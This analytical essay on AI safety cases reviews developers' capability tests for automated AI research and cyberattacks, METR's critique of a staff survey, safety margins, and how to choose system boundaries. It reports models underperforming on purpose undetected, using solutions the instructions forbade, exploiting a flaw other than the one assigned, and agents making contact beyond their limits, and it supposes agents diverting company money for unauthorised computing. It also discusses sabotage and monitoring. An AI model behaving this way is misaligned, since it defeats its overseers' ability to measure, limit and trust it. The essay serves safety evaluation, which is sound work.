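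The drawback is delay, because progress is noisy and even a year of data left METR with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A company that waited for a full year of measurements before declaring that its pace had doubled would by then have made two years' worth of progress at the old pace. Anthropic's August report covered models as of July 15, and the company announced that it had met the threshold on November 10, almost four months later. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made nearly eight months' worth of progress in that time.

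Anthropic's wording reduces the delay by counting progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed, and the November announcement relied on expectations. This is an advantage over Google DeepMind's acceleration level, which applies only once the acceleration has happened. But a forecast depends on judgement, and the people making it work for the company that would bear the consequences. METR has recommended tracking measures that might change earlier, such as algorithmic efficiency and how much a company spends on each input to its research, but these are among the figures companies most want to keep secret. Outsiders can rerun a capability test on a released model, but they would need a company's internal records to work out its rate of progress.

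A company can also remain below the threshold after a large change in how it works. Suppose a shortage of chips stopped training computation from growing. On Anthropic's 2025 figures, software would then have to improve more than three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Agents could be doing most of the research while the company's measured pace was still below the threshold. A pause in hiring or a string of failed training runs could hide the same change. A slow rate of progress is therefore not enough for an inability argument, which needs to show that the company's agents would be unable to produce rapid progress once the shortage ended.

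The rate also doesn't show which model is responsible, which matters because many duties in safety policies still apply to models. In version 3.0 of its policy, for example, Anthropic required outside review of a significantly redacted *Risk Report* if the report covered a "highly capable" model, defined as one that could compress two years of progress into one. It also promised to delay development if necessary when it had such a model, or would soon have one, and had clear evidence that no competitor was close. Evidence that the company as a whole has doubled its pace doesn't establish which of its models, if any, fits that definition. The acceleration may come from several models in succession, or from better tools around an old one.

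METR (2026) assessed the model and the company separately in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. It asked whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Opus 5.5 was in development. Evidence about one question doesn't necessarily answer the other. If research was already fast before the model arrived, another model or another cause was responsible, and a powerful new model may not yet have affected the company's pace. METR did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

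The two kinds of finding also call for different responses. A developer can withhold a dangerous model, restrict who uses it or add safeguards to it. If the pace of research is dangerous, the developer has to change how it does research, for instance by limiting what agents may do or by slowing down. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that while METR's researchers were at Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. In October, Anthropic announced plans for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by January 15, 2027. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company treats the speed of research as a separate question from safeguards on individual models.

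## Do capability tests reach the system the claim is about?

Claims about automated research concern what a developer's agents, and often its staff, could achieve together, but most of the tests behind those claims give one agent a short task with a clear answer. This mismatch mattered little while agents failed the tests, because agents that can't complete short tasks alone are unlikely to automate research together. By early 2026 the strongest models were passing most of the tests, so developers had to look for other evidence.

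### How Anthropic ruled out automated research in February 2026

In its February *Risk Report*, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 was "not at (or very close to)" the point of fully automating the work needed to advance research in key fields. It supported the claim mainly by comparing the model with one entry-level researcher.

The comparison makes sense up to a point, because AI that can't do a research department's junior jobs can't do all of the department's work. But a group of agents might be able to do a junior job even if a single agent fails at it.

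Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 gives the test results. In many of the tests, an agent had to improve machine-learning code, and Anthropic had estimated how long an expert would need to reach a given score.

| Task | Opus 4.6 | Comparison level |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 34 times faster | 4 times (4 to 8 hours of expert work) |
| Speeding up kernels, the low-level code that runs on AI chips | 427 times faster at best | 300 times (about 40 hours) |
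| Writing a compiler for an unusual programming language | 65.83% of the complex tests | 90% (about 40 hours) |
| Small research projects like those of Anthropic's staff | 0.6124 | 0.6 (below this, not an entry-level researcher) |
| Hard software bugs | 21.24 of 45 on average | 22.5 |

An evaluation is saturated when models score too high for it to show what they cannot do. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research, and that these tests no longer helped show that the model was below the threshold. Opus 4.6 still failed a few, such as the compiler task, but a junior researcher might also fail that task.

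The finding therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether three months of work on scaffolds and tools would probably turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

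The staff were doubtful because, they said, Opus 4.6 could not manage a week of ordinary, ambiguous work by itself, struggled to revise its plans, and lacked "taste" in finding simple solutions. Several also thought it had enough "raw power" for the job, and some had seen it finish a junior researcher's week of work in under a day with some help. That last observation suggests a large speed-up when a person and an agent work together, but it had little bearing on the survey's question, which was about replacing the person.

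Anthropic had some better evidence from its records of everyday use, in which Opus 4.6 had failed many research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. The tasks were real work, though perhaps nobody had tried to get the model's best performance. Anthropic itself called its case more tenuous than for any previous model and, as a precaution, published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

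### METR's criticism of the survey

The most damaging criticism of the survey in METR's May 2026 review is that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the responses are compatible with any probability from 0 to 50%. If all 16 Anthropic staff surveyed had put the model's chance of crossing the threshold at 30%, the result would still have been 0 out of 16.

METR also doubted that staff could answer the question well. The developers in its 2025 trial had misjudged how much AI helped them on tasks they had just finished. Anthropic's question was harder because it asked people to predict what a model could do inside a scaffold that nobody had built. METR was especially sceptical of such predictions from people who had spent little time with the model, and some of the staff's experience was with earlier versions of Opus 4.6.

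Choosing better respondents is difficult. Anthropic deliberately included people who were not heavy users, because the heaviest users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate. But it acknowledged that people need substantial experience with a model to have an informed opinion of it.

METR considered several other problems minor. The survey sampled only sixteen people. Its title named ASL-4, the stricter safety level at stake, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. METR saw no sign that anyone had put strong pressure on these people, but it received only summaries of the conversations. Even a neutral follow-up could bias the result if only one side gets a chance to reconsider.

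One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. According to METR, the accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as received and one that allowed for Anthropic's expected correction of this point, and recommends the first.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of its own evaluations and the model's record in public use. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which METR found helpful but insufficient. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the original *Risk Report*.

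Much of that outside evidence appeared only after Anthropic released the model, so it could not have justified the release. Public use is also an imperfect guide to what could happen inside Anthropic, because customers lack the company's unreleased code and its staff's knowledge of how to train a frontier model.

METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, a record of how long each person had used the model, and an answer such as "<1% chance". These changes would give a more accurate measure of staff opinion, but the opinions could still be wrong because staff would have no more experience with the future scaffold.

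### Anthropic's August report and OpenAI's Astra

By August, Anthropic was making a claim about its whole research staff. Mowshowitz quotes the new *Risk Report* as concluding that AI could not "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers". Part of the evidence was a new test, CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of research problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic left out problems that Claude Mythos Preview could solve reliably, which kept the test from saturating immediately. The unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

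CoBench is closer to real research than the older tests, and 62.8% is well short of 85%. But somebody had already noticed every problem in it, judged it worth solving and solved it, so a model could reach 85% and still be poor at choosing what to work on. A model that stayed below 85% could also greatly speed up the researchers who make those choices. Newer models don't always score higher, either. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, below the older Mythos Preview's 54.8%.

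The staff's opinions had also shifted. Mowshowitz reports that substantial numbers of engineers now thought AI might fully replace junior employees within several months, so the February question would probably have produced a different result. Anthropic acknowledged that it was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

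OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two very different ways the company tested the model. For AI self-improvement, it used five sets of tasks. In one, Astra had to debug 41 real research experiments whose bugs had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It solved 78.05%, below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of reaching its High threshold. In another, an agent had five hours and one H100, a powerful AI chip, to improve a small model.

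OpenAI went much further in its cybersecurity test, giving Astra web access, its standard Codex scaffold at a very high reasoning setting, and up to 64 subagents that it could direct. Astra had to break into a widely used web browser through previously unknown flaws. It succeeded after 29 hours, but experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release.

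| Assessment | System the claim concerns | System tested | Left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research, February | Whatever could automate whole fields of research | One agent on tasks worth up to about 40 expert hours, plus staff predictions | Teams of agents, and staff working with agents |
| Anthropic's August report, automated research | AI in place of the entire research staff | A model diagnosing problems that people had already solved, plus staff views | Choosing the problems |
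| OpenAI, self-improvement | A research staff with AI assistants | An agent debugging past experiments or training small models | The researchers, and frontier-scale training |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Astra with the right tools and access | Up to 64 subagents with web access, for 12 to 41 hours | Expert advice, deliberately excluded |
| Anthropic, virology, February | Experts using Opus 4.6 to plan a dangerous virus | PhD-level experts using Opus 4.6 for three days | More time, and laboratory work |

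The last two tests come closest to the systems their claims are about. The virology trial included people because its claim was about people. OpenAI's experts supervised the browser test but were not allowed to share ideas with Astra, because the threshold concerns attacks that nobody guides step by step.

OpenAI's self-improvement tests are a less direct measure of their threshold, which the company defines by how much AI adds to its research staff. None of the five tests measures what researchers achieve with Astra. OpenAI notes that successfully training a small model does not show that a system can design and carry out a frontier training run. Failure at the small task would be fairly good evidence that an agent could not do the large one, but Astra did better on the small task than its predecessor, so developers can rely on that evidence less with each model.

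### Where the tests fall short

The kernel task shows how much testing in a single scaffold can underestimate a model. In Anthropic's standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached a best speed-up of 190 times, a little less than Anthropic estimates an expert would manage in eight hours. In an experimental scaffold it reached 427 times, beyond the 300 times estimated to take an expert about 40 hours. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model was held back partly by existing tools. A tester with only the standard scaffold would have wrongly placed the model below the 40-hour level.

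Time limits can have the same effect. OpenAI would have recorded a failure if it had stopped the browser test after a day. Yet the self-improvement test in which agents improve a small model allows only five hours, half what the full benchmark allows. A shorter test is a sensible way to compare models cheaply, but it can't show what an agent would do with a week.

Anthropic usually ran its tests of AI research 30 times each and in most cases reported the best score. The best score suits an inability claim better than an average would, but 30 straight failures are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of almost 10% per run. For the software bugs, Anthropic averaged over ten runs. The model solved an average of 21.24 of the 45 bugs, below the threshold of 22.5, but the number it solved at least once could be well above that threshold. In one of Irregular's cybersecurity suites,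 Astra averaged a 59% success rate but solved nine of the ten challenges at least once.

In the research tests described in the system cards, neither company had a team of agents divide a large project among themselves. The browser test shows that such experiments are feasible, at least with dozens of agents. But AI companies run far larger fleets, and a project with 64 subagents is weak evidence about a project with thousands.

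Short test windows affect people as well as agents. In the virology trial, experts using Opus 4.6 had three days and made an average of 6.6 critical errors in their plans, while experts using the older Opus 4.5 had four days and made an average of 5.6. Because the time limits differed, Anthropic could not tell how much of the difference in errors came from the model.

A model might also fail a test on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected when told to. *Claude Opus 4.6* by Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had another model search 1,000 test transcripts for signs of deliberate underperformance.

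Some errors make a system look more capable than it is. In one cybersecurity test, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different published flaw from memory. In two parts of a kernel test, Opus 4.6 used solutions that the instructions explicitly forbade. Overestimates are less dangerous than underestimates in an inability argument, but they still make it harder to tell how close a model is to a threshold.

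### Further training as a test

A tester can fine-tune a model, or train it further, to check whether it failed a task because it lacked the ability. The tester trains the model on worked solutions to some tasks that resemble the dangerous one, then tests it on other similar tasks. If the score jumps after a few examples, the model probably had most of the skill already and had failed because it misread the format, refused, or underperformed deliberately. If the score barely moves after a great deal of training, inability becomes a more plausible explanation.

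Anthropic says it prepared Opus 4.6 for its autonomy tests with tools, improved prompts, longer inputs, self-reflection and external memory, but it does not mention further training on similar tasks. Such training would have made the remaining failures stronger evidence of inability. For example, if Opus 4.6 had still been unable to write the compiler after training on a hundred other compilers, Anthropic would have had a much better reason to say that the task was beyond the model.

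The method takes far more expert time for long tasks, which is where developers now need it. An expert would need about 800 hours to write a hundred worked solutions to one-day tasks, but about 16,000 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work, to write a hundred for month-long research projects. A company could use its past projects instead, but its records may omit the false starts and decisions that an agent would need to learn from, and they can't include solutions to projects that no one has completed.

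Fine-tuning also changes the system under test. Anthropic lightly trained a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to refuse less often in classified government work, and found that in some cases it cooperated with misuse beyond what the company had intended. Such side effects can be useful in a test for inability because refusals hide ability. But training too heavily on a narrow set of tasks may damage the model's other skills or teach it something new, and the score would then be for a model that nobody plans to deploy.

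Training one agent also doesn't teach it to work with other agents. Experiments by Zarov and colleagues suggest that models trained to work in an organisation do better than models without that training in the same roles. A developer who wants to show that a fleet is incapable might therefore have to train the whole fleet, but few worked examples exist of a thousand agents completing a research project together.

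### What outside testers can add

Outside testers can try scaffolds and attacks the developer's staff did not think of, and they have less reason to hope for a particular result. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, had one week to test Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity. It tried the model alone on hundreds of challenges and also as an assistant to experts working on real tasks, so it tested two of the systems that a safety case might need to cover. The tests revealed several previously unknown software flaws.

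A week of testing can be long enough to discover a capability but too short to rule one out. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* (2026) criticizes the fact that outside testers now get only days, because new models arrive every month or two.

Outside tests can also use a smaller system than the developer's tests. Irregular tested Astra without public internet access and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets (software with all its usual protections). In OpenAI's tests, with web access and up to 64 subagents, Astra broke into the official release of a browser and a hardened operating system. The targets were different, so the results don't contradict each other. But if OpenAI had relied on Irregular's result alone, it might have concluded that Astra could not break into well-protected software.

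Access to internal models, which four companies gave METR for its pilot in early 2026, solves part of this problem. But outsiders still lack the means to recreate a company's working conditions. To test whether agents could build a successor, they would need a large share of the company's chips for weeks and the cooperation of its research staff, and no company is likely to lend them these.

### A worked safety margin

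Because no test can include everything, a developer can require a safety margin between the test result and the threshold. Let r be the test result and T the dangerous level. Suppose the developer expects better scaffolds, larger budgets and other additions to multiply the result by k<sub>1</sub>, k<sub>2</sub> and so on. The margin is wide enough if

r × k<sub>1</sub> × k<sub>2</sub> × … < T.

Suppose, for illustration, that a 300-fold speed-up were dangerous. In the kernel results, the experimental scaffold raised Opus 4.6's best speed-up from 190 to 427 times, so k<sub>1</sub> is about 2.25. To leave room for another scaffold improvement of that size, the developer should accept only models that score below 300 / 2.25, or about 133, in the standard scaffold. Opus 4.6 scored 190, well over this limit.

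Suppose a different model scores 120. An equally helpful scaffold would raise its score to about 270, which is still below 300, so the margin is wide enough to allow for better scaffolds.

The developer then deploys thousands of agents. Suppose the best result from thousands of runs is 1.2 times the best from the 30 test runs. The fleet would reach 120 × 2.25 × 1.2 = 324, which is over the threshold. The model is the same and the original calculation was correct, but it covered only scaffolds. To allow for both scaffolds and the larger number of runs, the developer should have set the limit at about 111. If larger budgets multiply the result by another 1.3, the limit falls to about 85.

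Leaving a factor out of the formula is the same as setting it to 1, which assumes that the addition makes no difference. A developer who calculates a margin from scaffold experiments alone therefore assumes that more agents, more computation and human help add nothing.

Even a complete list of factors would give only a rough answer. The improvements may overlap, for example if a better scaffold already makes good use of extra computation, or they may reinforce one another and do more than the formula predicts. A factor measured on one model may be wrong for the next. And some additions, such as laboratory equipment or a computing cluster, can't be expressed as a multiple.

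The margin also depends on where the developer sets the threshold. In earlier virology trials, Anthropic treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors as an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8 because it judged that even a few errors would stop someone from carrying out the plan in a laboratory. The experts using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, so the change widened the apparent margin from 2.1 errors to 4.8. That judgment may well be right, and the model would have passed under either figure, but more than half of the new margin comes from moving the threshold.

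### Cost, time and evidence from real use

Developers can reasonably object that testing ever larger systems is expensive and uses chips that could otherwise train models or run them for customers. But how much they spend on testing is partly a matter of priorities. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, took 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips. That would give a research agent 100 such chips for almost 12 weeks. A company that can afford such a search could afford at least a few long tests of automated research.

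Anthropic now reviews a model before its own staff start using it. According to Mowshowitz, this review is much shorter than the one before public release, consists mostly of discussions among key staff, and relies largely or entirely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic presents the limited review as a practical necessity. Mowshowitz dislikes it and accepts that the alternatives would be expensive, but argues that companies will increasingly have to adopt them anyway.

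For Model 2, Anthropic began with limited internal use in places with better controls. This is a sensible compromise, since the company can watch agents work with staff on real projects before giving them wider access. But for the first few weeks, safety depends on the controls, because the evidence of inability isn't yet available.

The developers' best reply is that everyday use is better evidence than any artificial test. Anthropic argues that measuring AI's effect on the company's own research could be more efficient, and ultimately more accurate, than building a fixed set of tasks. Everyday use includes the tools, other agents and people that most tests leave out. It also keeps producing new and harder tasks, so it doesn't saturate the way a benchmark does.

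This is convincing for claims about the speed of research, because staff who want to finish their projects have a strong reason to get as much as they can from their agents. It is much less convincing for rare or harmful acts. Staff don't try to get agents to design a weapon or escape from a server in their ordinary work, so months of use without such an event show mainly that nobody tried to cause one.

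## How should a safety case choose its boundary?

A developer has to choose the system boundary before testing, because the boundary determines what the tests must include. Four rules for choosing it are plausible. The developer can make its claim about the model alone, define the system separately for each threat, take the largest system anyone could realistically assemble, or leave the system undefined and measure outcomes. Safety engineers have faced the same choice with chemical plants and aircraft for decades, and they make it before they argue that the system is safe.

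### Defining the system first

According to Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, a standard text in safety engineering, a system is an abstraction, and whoever defines it can draw its boundary anywhere. Leveson recommends drawing it around the conditions the designer can control. For example, whether a leak from a chemical plant kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on where people live, which the plant's designers don't control. So it is most useful for them to define the hazard as an uncontrolled release of chemicals and treat the wind and the neighbours as part of the environment.

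Designers still have to think about that environment. Leveson defines a hazard as a condition of the system that leads to an accident under some set of worst-case environmental conditions, so the plant's designers should assume that the wind is blowing towards the town. The environment can also get worse, for instance if people build houses closer to the plant, so Leveson wants someone to analyse the larger system too, including zoning laws and evacuation plans. Similarly, an AI developer controls its own scaffolds and permissions but not the price of chips or the scaffolds that outsiders write.

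A system description should state what is inside the boundary, what belongs to the environment, what is out of scope, and how the system may change while the claim is in force. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) sets out these requirements and applies them to an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write its robots' software. The system includes the model in RobotCorp's own scaffold, the agent's permissions and the checks on the agent's code. The model as Google supplies it, the internet and RobotCorp's corporate functions belong to the environment.

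Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that AI researchers have adopted the safety case without enough of the engineering behind it. In safety engineering, the work begins with defining the system and its setting, and the safety case covers the system from early design until retirement. Feakins and colleagues think that Clymer and colleagues, among others, focus too much on the decision to deploy. For example, an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. Feakins and colleagues also object to writing a separate safety case for one stage of training, because choices at one stage affect the others.

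This criticism is a little unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who describe a safety case as a living document that developers start during design and update after release. But inability arguments do have this weakness, because they often consist of little more than tests that the model failed shortly before release. The attack on Hugging Face showed that a system boundary also has to cover the period before release.

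However, safety engineering does not supply a ready-made boundary for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists boundary-setting as an unsolved problem. Companies reuse one model in many products, and there is no standard way to record everything a product depends on or who is responsible for each connection. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this creates blind spots where parts from different suppliers meet.

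### Make the claim about the model

A claim about a model is easy to compare and reuse, because the same weights may run in thousands of products. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to give customers a "component safety case", as suppliers do in other safety-critical industries. For example, a supplier can design a car part without knowing which car it will go into. The supplier states the conditions under which its safety claim holds, and the carmaker that buys the part has to show that the car meets them.

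Such a claim is hard to write without relying on a particular setting. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the clear structure of the inability argument that Google DeepMind published about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind argued that a model covertly pursuing its own aims could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human and enough situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

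But a model needs stealth only if someone is watching it. Barrett and colleagues point out that the argument assumed Google's own oversight, which customers do not get when they buy the model, so it was arguably a control argument. A company that let the agent change its software without review could suffer serious harm even if the agent were bad at stealth.

A claim about a model alone is therefore either incomplete or very strong. If it does not specify a setting, customers cannot tell whether it applies to them. If it means the model is incapable in every setting, the developer has to consider the best scaffold, the largest fleet and the most skilled users.

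### Let each threat determine the system

Each kind of harm requires different resources, so each can have its own system boundary. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the yearly harm from one type of attack as

expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 break-ins a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $10 million. If AI agents let the same criminals make 10,000 attempts with no more skill, it rises to $100 million. A claim that the AI does not make attackers more skilled concerns only P, so it would still be true.

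For these break-ins, the developer needs to assess a fleet. For a biological weapon, it needs to assess a person with a laboratory and access to the model. For sabotage inside an AI company, it needs to assess the agents and their permissions.

Anterola and colleagues also multiply expected harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. They set this factor at 1 for a model the public can use through the developer's servers, and below 1 for one with restricted access. It can exceed 1 for a model that anyone can download, because users can copy it, train it further and remove its safeguards. The figures in their cyber calculations are largely illustrative assumptions, and for biological weapons they found too little evidence to set a limit.

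The main weakness of this rule is that it covers only the threats on the developer's list. Threats can also combine. Barrett and colleagues consider an agent that diverts a company's money to pay for unauthorised computing power. If the agent succeeded, it would have more resources for every other kind of harm, so a developer who assessed each threat separately would set all the other boundaries too narrowly.

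### Assume the largest realistic system

A claim about the largest realistic system is the broadest, because it also covers every smaller system inside it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines its subject almost this broadly, including agents, groups of agents and robots built on frontier models. It treats the frontier as shifting with tools, permissions and operating environments.

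The rule makes the claim harder to support, and the claim may be false, as the successor claim is for a company's staff and agents together. The rule can also make an ordinary threat look like the worst one. For example, a developer assessing petty fraud would have to consider the resources of a government, although governments have little reason to commit it.

### Measure outcomes

The fourth approach doesn't require listing the system's parts. Anterola and colleagues propose a rate-of-progress threshold for AI research that a new model crosses if it breaks the usual trend. One could apply the same idea to society, for example by tracking losses from cybercrime.

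Society-wide measurements are often too rough to show how much harm one model adds. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An estimate this uncertain could not reveal a $50 billion increase caused by a new model. The choice of baseline also matters. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if each company compares its model only with the latest alternatives, every release may seem to add little risk while the total keeps rising.

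Outcomes also become visible only after the harm has happened. A company can respond to a gradual rise in fraud, but it needs to know whether its model can cause a catastrophe before one happens.

### The four rules in three settings

| Rule | Public chatbot | Agents inside an AI company | Public or stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about the model | Works for harm that one conversation could cause, but misses mass use | Misses permissions, the number of agents and the staff | Weak, because further training can change the model itself |
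| Let the threat decide | Separates a novice asking about weapons from a fraudster with 10,000 accounts | Separates sabotage by agents from rapid progress by agents and staff together | Works if the developer can foresee who might use the weights |
| Largest realistic system | Demanding but possible, because the developer runs the servers | Makes the successor claim false unless the claim includes a time limit | Safest, because the developer cannot restrict later use |
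| Measure outcomes | A useful check on common harms | Good for research speed, poor for hidden sabotage | Too late, because nobody can recall the weights |

No single rule works well everywhere, but a developer can combine them. It should start with the threats, since these determine whose resources matter. For each threat, it should make its inability claim about the largest system the people or agents involved could realistically assemble. Tests of the model are evidence for that claim, and measured outcomes can show that the boundary was too narrow.

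A safety case for a public chatbot should assume that a fraudster will open many accounts and write a good scaffold, but not that the fraudster has a government's budget. For agents used inside an AI company, the safety case should assume no willing accomplices when assessing sabotage, but include the whole research staff when assessing the speed of progress.

Leveson advises drawing the boundary around what the designer controls. Control determines what the designer can fix, but the designer should still assume the worst about the surroundings. The advice therefore doesn't justify assessing the model alone, even though the developer controls nothing after the weights are stolen, when the danger is greatest. The developer's last chance to act is when it decides how to protect the weights, or whether to publish them. Its assessment at that point should include the further training, hardware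 and engineers that a new owner could add.

### The objection that wide claims are unprovable

No test can rule out every future scaffold or team. When a system fails to cause harm in a test, that shows only that one arrangement did not work, and someone may later invent a better one. One view is therefore that developers cannot prove that no realistic system built on a model could cause a given harm, so they should make only narrower claims that they can test.

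Narrow claims have the same problem, since no test covers every prompt someone might give to a single model call. The problem gets worse as the boundary widens, because the developer has to consider combinations of scaffolds, agents and people. The objection is correct for a claim with no limits.

The usual reply is to limit the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses the term "constrained claim" for a claim that holds only under stated conditions. One of its examples is the claim that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text from internal sources. It also describes claims that hold only while the system stays within tested limits. A mechanism detects when the system leaves those limits, and the system then stops, continues in a reduced form, or hands over to a person.

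For an inability argument, the most useful limits are the budget, the number of agents, the skill of the people involved and an expiry date. RobotCorp's safety case shows how an expiry date can work alongside monitoring. Its main claim lasts three months and applies to one combination of model version, scaffold and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can still propose code changes but cannot merge them into the product until RobotCorp has repeated its evaluations.

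With limits in place, the developer can support the claim with a forecast, though not a mathematical proof, because there are endless possible scaffolds that cost less than $1,000 to run. It can estimate how much better the best untested arrangement is likely to be, add a safety margin, and state how confident it is. When the claim expires, the developer can compare the forecast with what users achieved and adjust the next margin.

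Some limits also require a control argument. Unlike an attacker's budget of $1,000, a company's cap of 5,000 agents is a safeguard, so the developer has to show that it works. Buhl and colleagues note that a safety case may also have to explain how the developer will prevent uses that it declares out of scope.

### When limits do not help

Limits are of little use if the developer can't observe or enforce them. Once weights are public, the developer can't count the agents running on them, and people can keep using them after the safety case expires. A limit on an attacker's budget also weakens as computation gets cheaper. If the price halves every year, the same money buys 32 times as much computation after five years. A safety case for public weights needs a margin large enough to cover all the years people might use them.

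Monitoring can also be too slow. OpenAI's fleet finished its Navier–Stokes proof within four days, so a company that counted its agents once a week could miss an entire project. RobotCorp reduces this problem by checking code before it enters the product. But if RobotCorp later discovers that the agent was misbehaving, shutting it down doesn't remove its code from robots that customers already own.

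Agents may themselves exceed the limits, as they did when they made contact in OpenAI's July test. RobotCorp's agent is not supposed to work on the safety case or the review process, but Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a policy so far. Without a technical barrier, someone could use the agent for that work, possibly without anyone noticing.

A developer can also choose limits that make the claim true but irrelevant. A claim about agents with a $100 budget is not reassuring if customers routinely spend $10,000. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that become a bureaucratic exercise, and a claim with unrealistic limits would be a good example.

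Finally, the system may be so capable that no useful limits would make the inability claim true. Barrett and colleagues expect that inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable frontier systems. A developer in that position should switch to a control or trustworthiness argument, because tightening the limits until the claim becomes true again would only hide the problem.

### The successor claim in full

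Below are four versions of the claim that a system "cannot build a more capable successor", each of which specifies the system. In all four, M is one fixed version of a model. A more capable successor is a general-purpose model that beats M, and any fine-tuned version of M that the claim covers, by a stated margin on a fixed set of benchmarks. The numbers are illustrative, and a real developer would base them on its own operations.

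For a model call, the claim could read:

> Between January 1 and March 31, 2027, no single output from M will contain a design and code that produce a more capable successor when someone runs them unchanged on our cluster. The claim covers M's original weights and versions fine-tuned with up to 1% of its training compute. M has no scaffold or tools and may use up to 1 million tokens per call. The claim covers up to 1 million calls, none of which receives another call's output. A senior research engineer may spend up to a day writing a prompt but may not correct the answer.

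The developer cannot train a frontier model to test each of M's answers, but it could ask M for complete recipes for training a small model and run each one unchanged. Counting failures is impractical for a claim about a million calls, so M would need to fail by a wide margin even on these small-model recipes, with the best prompts and after fine-tuning. The developer would also need an explanation for the failures, such as evidence that M cannot predict the results of experiments that nobody has run.

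For an agent:

> One agent running M cannot build a more capable successor within six months, in any run that starts between January 1 and March 31, 2027. This claim covers M's original weights and versions fine-tuned with up to 1% of its training computation. The agent may use any scaffold available by March 31, the internet, and all the tools our engineers use. Each run may use up to 100 billion tokens and as much computing power as we used to develop M. We will start at most 20 runs, with no contact between the agents. One senior engineer spends a day setting the goal for each run and gives no further help.

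The developer could have agents carry out a complete successor project on a small scale, from choosing the experiments to training the final model. It should try several good scaffolds, fine-tune the agent on records of past projects, and continue each run until more tokens stop helping. Repeated failure at a step that a full-size project also requires would be good evidence of inability. The developer would also have to show that the 20 agents cannot contact one another.

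For a fleet:

> Up to 5,000 agents running M cannot together build a more capable successor within six months, in any project that starts between January 1 and March 31, 2027. This claim covers M's original weights and versions fine-tuned with up to 1% of its training computation. The agents may use any scaffold available by March 31, including software for organising teams, along with the internet and all our engineers' tools. Each agent may use up to 10 billion tokens, and together they may use as much computing power as we used to develop M. All agents may exchange messages and files. One senior engineer spends a day setting the goal and gives no further help.

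Twenty failures by separate agents would be weak evidence for this claim. The developer should give the small successor project to teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, organise them in several ways, and if possible train the model to work in teams. The most convincing result would be that teams of every size fail at the same necessary step, even when they can save partial progress and try again. The developer also needs a live count of its agents and a technical barrier that stops the count from passing 5,000.

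For a human-AI deployment, the claim needs a time limit on the successor, because the company intends to build one:

> Our 600 research staff, working with up to 5,000 agents running M, cannot build a more capable successor in less than six months in any project that starts between January 1 and March 31, 2027. This claim covers M's original weights and versions fine-tuned with up to 1% of M's training computation. Staff and agents may use the internet, all our research tools and any scaffold available by March 31. Each agent may use up to 10 billion tokens, and the whole project may use as much computing power as we used to develop M. The agents may communicate with one another and with staff. The staff range from new graduates to leading researchers and work up to 50 hours a week.

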